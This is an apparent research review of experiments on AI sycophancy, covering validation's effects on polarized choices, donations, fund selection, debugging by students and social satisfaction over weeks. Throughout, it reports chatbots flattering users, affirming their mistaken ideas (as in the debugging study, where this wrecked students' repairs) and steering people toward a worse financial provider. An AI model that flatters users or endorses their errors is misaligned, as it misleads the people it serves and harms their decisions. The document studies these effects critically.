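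*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered by Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), could help separate the effects of agreement from those of information. The researchers plan to show 800 people AI answers to multiple-choice questions, with payments that encourage them to answer accurately and report their beliefs honestly. The AI will agree with wrong answers 45% of the time for some participants and 25% for others, but will give both groups correct answers about equally often. One planned outcome is how well participants predict their own later performance. The registration does not include results.

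### Backfire, extra time and random noise

The experiment provides strong evidence against backfire as the main reason validation narrowed the gap. Validation backfires when people notice that a chatbot is flattering them, become suspicious and reconsider. More validation should then have narrowed the gap further, but the gap was wider with more validation. Because the researchers randomly assigned the two levels of sycophancy, the difference can be attributed to the validation itself. Most of the dissenting experts had backfire in mind. Nearly three-quarters of those who predicted depolarization expected it to increase with sycophancy, and only 6 of the 249 predicted the pattern the experiment found.

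A conversation also gives people more time to think. Both kinds of chat lasted three minutes on average, so time can't explain why only the default-style chatbot clearly narrowed the gap. It could still explain part of that chatbot's effect, if extra thinking narrows the gap and stronger validation cancels this out. The experiment had no group that thought for three minutes without a chatbot, which would have tested this directly. The researchers instead checked whether the effect was larger in tasks on which people spent longer. They found no sign that it was (*p* = 0.86), but those tasks differ in many other ways.

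Finally, chatting might just make choices more random. Random changes pull people toward the middle if they start near the end of a scale, so the yes-or-no tasks need separate treatment. In the other 27 tasks, the gap narrowed somewhat more when choices were closer to the end of the scale, as this explanation predicts, but the pattern was not significant (*p* = 0.15). The improvement in accuracy is better evidence against noise, since random changes should make answers worse. But only seven tasks had a correct answer, so noise is harder to rule out in the others, such as the dictator game.

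### Donations, investments and problem-solving

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with human advice in another experiment with real money. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice.

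In 87% of conversations, the AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the participant was doing, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. The estimated difference between AI advice and no advice is not very precise, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published test, from about £10 less with AI to £1 more.

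Equal averages also don't show that validation had no effect. If the AI encouraged generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less, the two changes could cancel out. Maier and colleagues recorded first preferences only for people who received advice, so they couldn't measure how far apart generous and reluctant people were without it. Their study is good evidence against a large shift in average generosity, but it is not a second test of depolarization.

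The AI adapted its advice substantially to its users. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its validation may have had little effect on average donations because it recommended about as much as the human advisers did.

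Choices that affect people's pay can change a great deal when a chatbot promotes one option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two providers of the same index fund, one of which always left them with more money. The better choice was hard to spot because one provider charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 5% at the end, while provider B charges $4 and 1%. Before investment returns, a $100 purchase leaves $94.05 with A and $95.04 with B, but A is better for a $50 purchase.

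Compared with no advice, the share of people who chose the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. This is persuasion rather than validation, because the researchers decided which provider the chatbot would recommend regardless of what the participant preferred. But it shows that financial incentives do not protect people from bad advice. The harm could plausibly be similar if a chatbot argued only for the worse provider to a user who already favored it.

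*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) provides a closer example of harmful validation, in problem-solving. Novices worked on a complex problem with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one that corrected their misconceptions. Performance improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the highly sycophantic one. Unhelpful overreliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the highly sycophantic chatbot, and 71% of participants did not notice that the chatbots differed in sycophancy. The novices' mistaken ideas shaped what they asked, and the highly sycophantic chatbot built on those ideas instead of correcting them.

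### When the user's account is the only source

The chatbots in the paid tasks also had only the information participants gave them. But the ready-made opening message usually described the decision fairly, and about 86% of participants sent it unchanged. With that description, a chatbot often needed only general knowledge or simple arithmetic to find a good argument for the other side. For example, anyone who knows the rules of the shared fund can work out what happens if nobody contributes.

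General knowledge helps less in a quarrel because it doesn't include the other person's version of events, so information is less likely to outweigh validation.

Participants in the paid tasks had also formed their leanings only moments earlier, and they could change their minds about a marble or a stock fund without admitting that they had treated someone badly. Conlon and Schwardmann note that validation could have stronger effects when a decision involves a person's identity or ego.

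The results from the paid tasks therefore do not contradict what Cheng and colleagues found in their live chat about real conflicts. That experiment had no payoff and no group without a chatbot, while the paid tasks involved no existing relationships. A closer test would give pairs of friends a real disagreement over how to divide a payment. Some friends would describe the disagreement to a chatbot in their own words and others would not, and then each would decide how much to offer the other.

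## Do people trust, prefer and follow an AI that validates them?

People tend to trust a validating AI more than a disapproving one, and when given a choice, a majority picked it over neutral and challenging versions. They don't seem to want more validation than ordinary chatbots provide. In the largest test, a chatbot that offered more was slightly less popular. There is less evidence on whether validation leads people to act on an AI's mistakes, and it comes mainly from 24 students, who followed far more bad advice when a chatbot agreed with their misconceptions and mostly didn't notice the agreement.

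Studies often discuss all of this as "trust," but it covers four things:

- trusting an AI, which means rating it as capable or honest
- enjoying the conversation
- choosing the same AI again
- relying on its output, including its mistakes

A person can trust, prefer or follow an adviser without doing the other two. A shopper may enjoy a salesperson's compliments without believing them, and a patient may follow a brusque doctor's advice but see a different doctor next time.

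### Trust after approval and disapproval

At the end of their conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues had participants rate the adviser on 7-point scales. A standard questionnaire separately measured performance trust (the belief that the adviser is capable) and moral trust (the belief that it has integrity). Participants also rated the quality of the reply and how likely they were to return with similar questions. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after validation than after disapproval, with 95% confidence intervals.

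| Rating | 2a: vignettes, warm or neutral tone | 2b: vignettes, "human" or "AI" author | 3: live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

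All these differences are statistically significant. In the live chat, each is about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the effect on repair intention and about half the effect on feeling in the right.

In percentage terms, the paper reports that performance trust in 2a and the live chat was 6% to 8% higher after validation, moral trust was 6% to 9% higher, and the likelihood of returning was 13% higher. For the live chat, the 13% difference implies averages of about 5.3 after validation and 4.7 after disapproval. So even people the chatbot had criticized for eight rounds were, on average, more inclined to return than not. The paper's title refers to "dependence," but the experiments measured how likely participants said they were to return, not whether they did.

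Because the comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone, the gap could reflect resentment of criticism as much as gratitude for support. Higher trust in the validating chatbot also may not come from vanity. Someone who sincerely believes they treated their sister fairly has some reason to doubt the competence of an adviser who disagrees. But it is a mistake to treat the validating chatbot's agreement as a sign of competence, because it would have agreed with anyone.

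Trust ratings are also a poor guide to how much influence an adviser has. In 2b, crediting the reply to a person raised moral trust by 1.09 points, more than validation did, but did not make validation significantly more influential. The warning labels lowered trust without clearly reducing the chatbot's influence.

In 2a, validation raised moral trust less when the reply was warm and casual (interaction −0.57, 95% confidence interval −1.14 to 0.00). The published estimates suggest that the 0.61 in the table applies to replies in a neutral tone. If so, validation raised moral trust by only about 0.04 points when the tone was warm. The interval extends almost to zero, so this could be a chance result, but an experiment designed to separate agreement from friendliness found something similar.

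### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a chatbot's opinions and its manner independently. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. They chose the topic because opinions on it were fairly evenly divided in an earlier survey, with 45% positive and 40% negative.

Every conversation began with a balanced overview. After the participant gave an opinion, the "adaptive" chatbot took the same side, offering only benefits to supporters and only risks to skeptics. The "consistent" chatbot kept presenting both sides. Half of each type had instructions to compliment the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" The other half had instructions to avoid praise and emotion.

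Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, based on whether its replies felt artificial, insincere or designed to please. Higher scores mean more authentic:

| Manner | Presented both sides | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic (*p* = 0.033 for the interaction). Sun and Wang suggest that people accept praise or agreement alone without much thought but become suspicious when a chatbot offers both.

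The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence for either of the two changes behind it. The published standard errors are about 0.2 points per group, so neither the drop of 0.48 with compliments nor the rise of 0.38 without them would be significant alone. Participants also barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and similar qualities and the neutral ones 4.81.

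According to the abstract, adapting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. But Sun and Wang report the interaction between adapting and compliments only for authenticity. They then linked authenticity to trust with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Adapting's effect through authenticity on ratings of the chatbot's reliability and expertise was 0.16 points lower when the chatbot was complimentary than when it was neutral. The effect was 0.14 points lower for emotional trust and 0.12 points lower for the intention to use the chatbot again.

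People were also less irritated by a chatbot that took their side and less inclined to look for flaws in its replies (2.09 against 2.75 on a 7-point scale, *p* = 0.004). Sun and Wang estimate that this difference raised ratings of the chatbot's reliability and expertise by 0.25 points. Their figures imply that seeming less authentic lowered the complimentary chatbot's ratings by only about 0.09 points. These estimates come from separate analyses, so they can only be combined roughly, but they suggest that agreement may have raised trust overall even when it came with compliments. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it shows that one part of trust, the sense that the chatbot means what it writes, can fall when agreement and praise come together.

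The written comments fit this account. Twenty-six participants who used the complimentary, adaptive chatbot expressed skepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man." A participant whose chatbot agreed without compliments credited their own arguments, writing, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars." If that reaction is typical, a developer who removed the compliments but kept the agreement would make the validation harder to recognize.

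Participants' opinions of self-driving cars did not change significantly overall (*p* = 0.397). Participants therefore differed in how they saw the chatbot even though it did not persuade them much, at least after six minutes.

### Choosing between three styles

In a preregistered experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people choose between three versions of GPT-4o, which shows a preference that ratings of a single chatbot can't. Participants described a personal situation on which they wanted advice and discussed it with each version for three turns. One version validated them, one was neutral and one challenged their views with counterarguments. The versions appeared in random order as Models A, B and C. Participants then selected the one they would most want to continue talking to.

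Of the three versions, 54.6% of participants chose the one that validated them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the two non-validating versions. The preference did not vary significantly with the topic or the order of the versions.

People who picked the validating AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging AI to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often cited objective advice as a reason. Many participants thus seem to have chosen validation for comfort, without assuming that it came with better advice, which isn't necessarily a mistake if they wanted to feel heard.

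Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports these reasons, which could have been rationalizations because people gave them after choosing. The researchers randomly assigned 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either the validating or the neutral AI. The validating AI scored higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54), recognizing the participant's strengths (*d* = 0.73) and giving confidence about what to do next (*d* = 0.39). Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives were almost the same for both AIs (*d* = 0.07, not significant).

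The choice experiment captured first impressions, since three turns leave little time for people to tire of agreement. Participants also tried all three styles in a row, which made the contrast unusually obvious. The neutral AI used no affirming language, so it was probably less validating than an ordinary chatbot. The result therefore shows that many people prefer some validation to none, but not that they would prefer a chatbot more validating than the one they already use.

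### When extra validation made a chatbot less popular

Conlon and Schwardmann compared their default-style and more sycophantic chatbots. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, then said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly selected 1% of participants.

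| Measure | Average across both versions | Effect of extra validation |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 |
| Enjoyment, 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points |

The declines in usefulness and enjoyment are statistically significant but tiny. The decline in repeat choices is significant only at the lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 percentage points, so any average preference for the extra validation is probably very small. Replacing the underlying model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 had larger effects, raising usefulness by 0.18 points and repeat choices by 5.3 percentage points.

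The choice was an imprecise measure because anyone who asked for a different chatbot got both the other model and the other level of validation. A participant who liked GPT-5.2 but disliked the flattery couldn't change only the flattery. Participants didn't know this, so they had little reason to answer strategically. The ratings of usefulness and enjoyment avoid this problem and point in the same direction.

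The slightly less popular chatbot also made people with opposite leanings more confident in their own sides. So validation can affect people even when they don't enjoy it more. This fits the political experiments, where Hedrih notes that people enjoyed the validation but one-sided facts changed their attitudes most.

### Does the appeal of validation level off?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point" for validation, the amount beyond which more would make users less satisfied. If so, adding validation to a cold or critical chatbot should make it more popular, while adding more to an agreeable one should do little or put people off.

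The experiments fit this pattern when arranged by what they compared:

| Experiment | Less validating AI | More validating AI | Which did people favor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproving | Validating | The validating one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | Neutral or challenging | Validating | The validating one |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | The default |
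| Naveed and Fain | Default | Strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default-style | More sycophantic | The default-style one, slightly |

Cheng and colleagues report that their validating chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Their experiment therefore compared disapproval with roughly the usual level of validation and did not test higher levels. In the opinion study by Naveed and Fain, the default version had the highest average satisfaction and trust scores of the four versions, although its lead over the sycophantic ones was not significant.

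No study measured the validation in all of these chatbots on one scale, so the order in the table is partly a guess. The results may also differ because the conversations were about different subjects. Ibrahim and colleagues studied personal situations, in which people may largely want to feel understood. Conlon and Schwardmann studied tax bills, investments and games with money, in which a user mainly needs information and gains little from validation. In an extra question before each task, their participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help with tasks that had a correct answer, and less likely to want it for moral ones.

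Sun and Wang's results suggest that the form of validation could matter too. A chatbot instructed to build confidence may offer open encouragement that people recognize and distrust, while one that simply takes the user's side might stay popular at much higher levels of validation.

Averages may also hide opposite tastes. If half of the participants wanted more validation and half wanted less, the average would barely move when validation changed, even though nobody was already getting the amount they liked best. This matters commercially because a company that lets users pick a chatbot's personality could give each group what it wants, and the people who most enjoy agreement would then get the most of it.

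One experiment could distinguish these explanations. It would use a single model at five or more levels of validation, from disapproving to unconditional, and assign people to discuss either a personal conflict or a problem with a correct answer. To separate agreement from compliments, some versions would offer only one of the two. Participants would return for several sessions and choose a version each time, so that their choices had real consequences and researchers could see each person's preferences.

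If the appeal of validation levels off in general, popularity should stop rising near the default level of validation in both kinds of conversation. If the subject explains the difference, people should prefer the strongest validation for personal conflicts but not for factual problems. If obvious praise puts people off, agreement without compliments should remain popular even at the highest level. If tastes differ, some people should consistently choose the strongest version and others consistently avoid it.

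### Following a chatbot that agrees with mistakes

The practical danger in liking a chatbot is acting on its mistakes, as novices did in the problem-solving experiment by Bo and colleagues. The participants were 24 undergraduates, aged 20 to 23, who knew the basics of machine learning. Each had to repair two programs that made poor predictions, one about people's incomes and one about wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In the income program, for example, the data contained ten times as many low earners as high earners, so the program learned too little about the high earners it was supposed to find.

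Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with the order and pairing balanced across students. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with the chatbot. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another AI model with access to the solutions listed the misconceptions in the student's message. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas despite these misconceptions, while the other had no such instruction and tended to correct the misconceptions.

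To score the repaired programs, the researchers used the F1 score, which rewards a program for finding the cases it is looking for and penalizes it for false alarms. They then calculated

*improvement = (student's F1 − original F1) ÷ (F1 with all errors fixed − original F1).*

A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% means the student matched the fully repaired program. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the highly sycophantic one. The 4.8% average is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference between the chatbots is large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 72 percentage points, calculated from the published test.

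Two researchers then classified how the students had used the chatbot's advice in every session. They counted a stretch of work as overreliance when a student raised a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student acted on it. Overreliance made up nearly half of the work with the highly sycophantic chatbot and about 3% with the other. One student asked about a problem the program did not have, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student said afterward, "I was lost... when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

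Students raised mistaken ideas about equally often with both chatbots (*p* = 0.52) and relied on them to a similar extent overall (*p* = 0.83). Validation therefore did not make students more likely to follow advice, and the outcome depended on whether the advice was good. Students can follow bad advice without trusting a chatbot too much. Warning people that a chatbot can be wrong might not prevent this, since a novice who doubts the advice may still have no better idea.

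The students' beliefs changed in a similar way. Before and after each session, they rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved them away from wrong beliefs, but the highly sycophantic one did not. The number of correct beliefs hardly differed between the chatbots, so correction helped mostly by making students more confident in the right views. The harm from sycophancy also appeared smaller among frequent AI users, but this pattern needs a larger test because the study had only 24 students, most of whom used AI every day.

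Several features of the design probably enlarged the gap in performance. The researchers encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot mistaken ideas to agree with. In ordinary use, many people would just ask what was wrong with the code, and the pilot sessions suggested that the two chatbots respond similarly to that question. The less sycophantic chatbot also had help that ordinary chatbots lack, because another model had used the answer key to identify the student's misconceptions. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may exaggerate the effect. It is strong evidence that agreeing with a novice's mistakes can ruin a task, but it does little to show how often this happens.

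In a much larger set of experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, AI advisers argued for assigned answers to reasoning questions, whether or not the participant already agreed. Only one finding concerns validation. Of the persuasive strategies the researchers identified in the conversations, flattery was most strongly associated with success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may simply have been more common in conversations that were already going well. If flattery does help, it could make people more receptive to good corrections as well as to bad advice.

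### Why so few students noticed

The students in the debugging study gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. The sample was too small to show that the ratings were equal, as the study would have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, like those in the live chat by Cheng and colleagues, about 70% of the time. But the gap in performance was more than twice that size, and the ratings showed no difference that large. Students did notice some of the consequences, saying that the less sycophantic chatbot had suggested more alternatives (*p* = 0.02) and that their program had improved more with it (*p* = 0.04).

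In interviews afterward, the researchers asked the 24 students whether the chatbots had differed. Seven described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable. Five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed none. Some students blamed themselves. One thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

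People can recognize sycophancy much more easily in other circumstances. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire that divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When participants used it to rate chatbots in personal and moral conversations, they scored the highly sycophantic ones far above the less sycophantic ones (*d* = 2.32). A gap that wide would put the average rating of the highly sycophantic chatbots above about 99% of the ratings of the others. The difference was much larger for uncritical agreement (*d* = 2.17) than for excitement (*d* = 0.46), so participants weren't just reacting to an excited tone.

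People answering the questionnaire judged a behavior that had been named for them, while the students had to notice it unprompted as they worked on a broken program under a deadline. Bo and colleagues had also built their chatbots to behave alike unless the student was mistaken. Students who needed correction would therefore have been unable to recognize unwarranted agreement, because they did not know their idea was wrong.

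## Do the effects last or build up over weeks?

None of the experiments covered here tested whether the effect of a single validating chat lasts for days or months. Only one varied validation over several weeks. After three weeks, people who used a validating AI were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used a neutral one, and they favored the AI more as a source of personal advice. They spent as much time with others as before, and their humility and self-image did not measurably change. There is little sign that the effects grew from one conversation to the next.

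### Persistence, accumulation and recovery

Suppose a chatbot assures someone that they were right to skip a cousin's wedding. The effect lasts if, two weeks later, they remain more confident of this than they were before the chat, without having discussed it with the chatbot again. It builds up if more chats of the same kind keep increasing their confidence. They recover if they return to their earlier view after they stop using the chatbot.

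Showing that an effect lasts requires a second measurement after a gap. Showing that it builds up requires repeated chats and a difference between groups that widens over time. Testing whether people recover requires a measurement some time after a period of regular use has ended. Cheng and colleagues tested none of these in their live chat experiment, because participants gave their ratings right after the conversation.

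Four studies followed people for longer, but only the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues varied validation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied what the chatbot knew about the user. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat about a personal problem with a chat about hobbies.

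| Study | Was validation varied? | Retest after one chat | Repeated use | Retest after repeated use ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | No | Three weeks | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | No | About a month later | Four weeks | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | No | Five days | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Two to three weeks later | No | No |

No study in the table measured recovery.

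### What single chats did to expectations of friends

Ibrahim and colleagues began with three short studies. In the first, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Each rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about it with either someone close to them or an AI. People typically associated emotional support and reassurance about their strengths with friends and family. In the second study, described earlier, a validating AI provided more of both than a neutral one.

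In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two AIs, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had used the validating AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand them, and also felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough. The effects did not depend on how close participants were to the person they had named.

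Participants were predicting a conversation they did not go on to have, and the friend might have understood at once. But if each validating chat makes talking to friends seem slightly harder, weeks of these chats could plausibly draw people away from their friends. The fourth study tested this.

### Three weeks with a validating AI

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,400 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analyzed 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a validating AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. All three AIs ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The challenging AI had a hidden earlier exchange in which a user told it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

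Participants in the AI groups had four conversations a week for three weeks, about personal situations they chose from a list of prompts. Each conversation lasted 7 to 20 turns, and the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The researchers measured most of the main outcomes before and after the three weeks, and asked every week how likely participants were to seek personal advice from their AI and from people close to them.

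The table compares the validating AI with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Effect of validation (*d*) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the AI over close others for advice | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
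| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No |

Participants in both groups still leaned toward friends and family over the AI for advice, but less so with the validating AI. This difference could be entirely because the validating AI was more appealing, rather than because participants had become less inclined to ask a friend. The weekly question was about the particular chatbot each participant had been using, and people tend to like a validating chatbot more than a neutral one. This would also fit the finding that time spent with others didn't change.

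The effect size (*d*) for this outcome is also somewhat larger than the more common method would produce. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference by the spread of participants' averages across the weeks, and averages vary less than single answers.

The result for social satisfaction is more worrying because it concerns life outside the chat. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale with the validating AI and 5.70 with the neutral one (adjusted *p* = 0.022). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the validating group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this outcome as exploratory, meaning they planned to measure it but did not make it a main hypothesis. The *p*-value is adjusted for several comparisons between groups within one set of hypotheses, but not for every outcome in the study.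 The finding needs a replication that tests it as the main prediction.

Most of the null results are evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones. The 95% interval for feeling understood by other people, calculated from the published *p*-value, is about −0.23 to 0.07, so the study can't rule out a decline as large as the one in social satisfaction. The interval for people's ratings of themselves against the average person is about −0.05 to 0.17, which makes a large boost to self-image after three weeks unlikely.

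### Why were people less satisfied?

Ibrahim and colleagues think the validating AI made other people look worse by comparison. Participants rated how well the AI and the people in their lives understood them. The people scored 0.56 points higher than the AI in the neutral group, but only 0.13 points higher in the validating group.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in satisfaction passed through this narrower lead. The calculation has two steps:

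- The validating AI narrowed the lead by 0.43 points.
- Among people in the same group, each point of lead went with roughly 0.18 points more satisfaction. (This figure follows from the published results.)

Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.08 points (95% confidence interval −0.135 to −0.029), or 41% of the total difference in satisfaction. After accounting for the lead, the remaining effect of validation is about −0.11 points, which is larger than the part the lead explains but no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.13).

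Random assignment supports the claim that validation lowered satisfaction, but not the claim about how it did so, because the gap between how understanding participants rated people and the AI was not randomly assigned. Someone who has had a disappointing month with friends will probably rate them as less understanding, which would narrow the gap. Low satisfaction would then be causing the narrower gap rather than resulting from it.

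The lead is also a difference between two ratings, and validation mainly raised the rating of the AI. People's rating of how well others understood them did not change significantly, but satisfaction with one's social life probably depends mostly on that rating. Subtracting one rating from the other can produce a statistical link between the chatbot and satisfaction even if feeling understood by an AI doesn't change how anyone sees their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood by the AI did not by itself explain the fall in satisfaction. They take this as evidence that the comparison with humans matters, but an artifact would produce the same result.

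An experiment could test the effect of comparison directly by giving everyone the validating AI and prompting only some participants to compare it with their friends. If comparison causes the harm, those participants should end up less satisfied than the others.

### Dropouts and the group without an AI

In the AI groups, 84.3% of participants completed all 12 sessions, and in the group with no AI, 90% completed both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions (*p* = 0.36). The test statistic and *p*-value match a comparison of three groups, so the test probably covered only the AI groups, which is the comparison that matters for the main results.

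The researchers kept everyone in their assigned group, including people who dropped out, and used all the answers each person gave. Their method assumes that these answers account for any difference between those who stayed and those who left. If some people quit because the validating AI had begun to irritate them, and their earlier answers didn't reflect this, the results would be slightly biased. A large error seems unlikely because dropout was similar across the three AIs.

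The no-AI group had no task between its two surveys, so it has no session ratings or weekly preferences for an assigned chatbot. On the remaining outcomes, a comparison with this group would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of spending 12 sessions thinking about personal problems. The findings on advice and social satisfaction are easier to attribute to validation because they come from comparing two groups that both did the sessions.

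### Did the effects grow?

A difference of 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations measures how far apart the groups were, but not whether the gap was still growing. The ratings after each conversation are better evidence of change over time. Participants with the validating AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. Only the ratings of feeling understood rose over the three weeks, while the others stayed flat or declined slightly.

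The same modest effect seems to recur in each conversation rather than escalate. People felt better after each chat with the validating AI, but their overall emotional well-being did not differ from that of people who used the neutral or challenging AI. After three weeks, they were also not significantly more certain of their perspectives than people who used the neutral AI, although they were more certain than people who used the challenging AI.

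Many people will use chatbots for much longer than three weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months. The lack of memory could also have limited the effects, because a chatbot that remembers a user's grievances could, in principle, validate them more precisely each time.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of one chat from that of many. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, ranging from colder and more formal to warmer, more humorous and more willing to claim to have feelings and experiences. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month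 later, without using the study's AI in between.

The researchers did not vary validation separately from warmth, but the two probably changed together. On a sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 36.9% at a very cold setting to 88.6% at a very warm one. Both settings were more extreme than any the participants encountered. A participant who grew attached to the warm version may have been responding to its agreement, jokes or claims to have feelings.

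Participants initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People tired slightly of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. A study with one session would have overestimated the long-term appeal of warmth, and the same could be true of validation.

Attachment followed a different pattern. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose over the month with all versions, slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the study's approaching end more than a steady build-up.

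Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by how their feelings about the AI changed. About 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. They used a one-sided test for this result (*p* = 0.025), which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test.

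The two trials gave different results on several longer-term outcomes:

| Warm versus cold versions | After four weeks of use | About a month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +1.29 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.93 | +0.88 (not significant) |

Both rows use 100-point scales. The simplest reading is that one session has little effect a month later, while repeated sessions change what people want and believe. This comparison calls for caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, although they recruited both groups from the same pool. Daily users also answered at the end of their last week of conversations, while the others answered after a long break. One session might have had an effect that faded, and the effects of daily use might fade just as much a month after it stops.

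Neither trial found that warmth changed people's emotional or social health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval excludes all but very small average effects over that period.

This study and the three-week experiment disagree about whether people come to feel more understood by their AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this feeling grew, but Kirk and colleagues found that it declined by 1.7 points a week across all versions. The studies used different models and questions, and half of the participants in the month-long trial discussed UK politics instead of their own lives. It is too early to conclude that chatbots generally make people feel more or less understood over time.

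### Does a chatbot that knows the user have stronger effects?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who discussed relationship topics with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had access to earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the user. The researchers did not vary how much the AI validated people.

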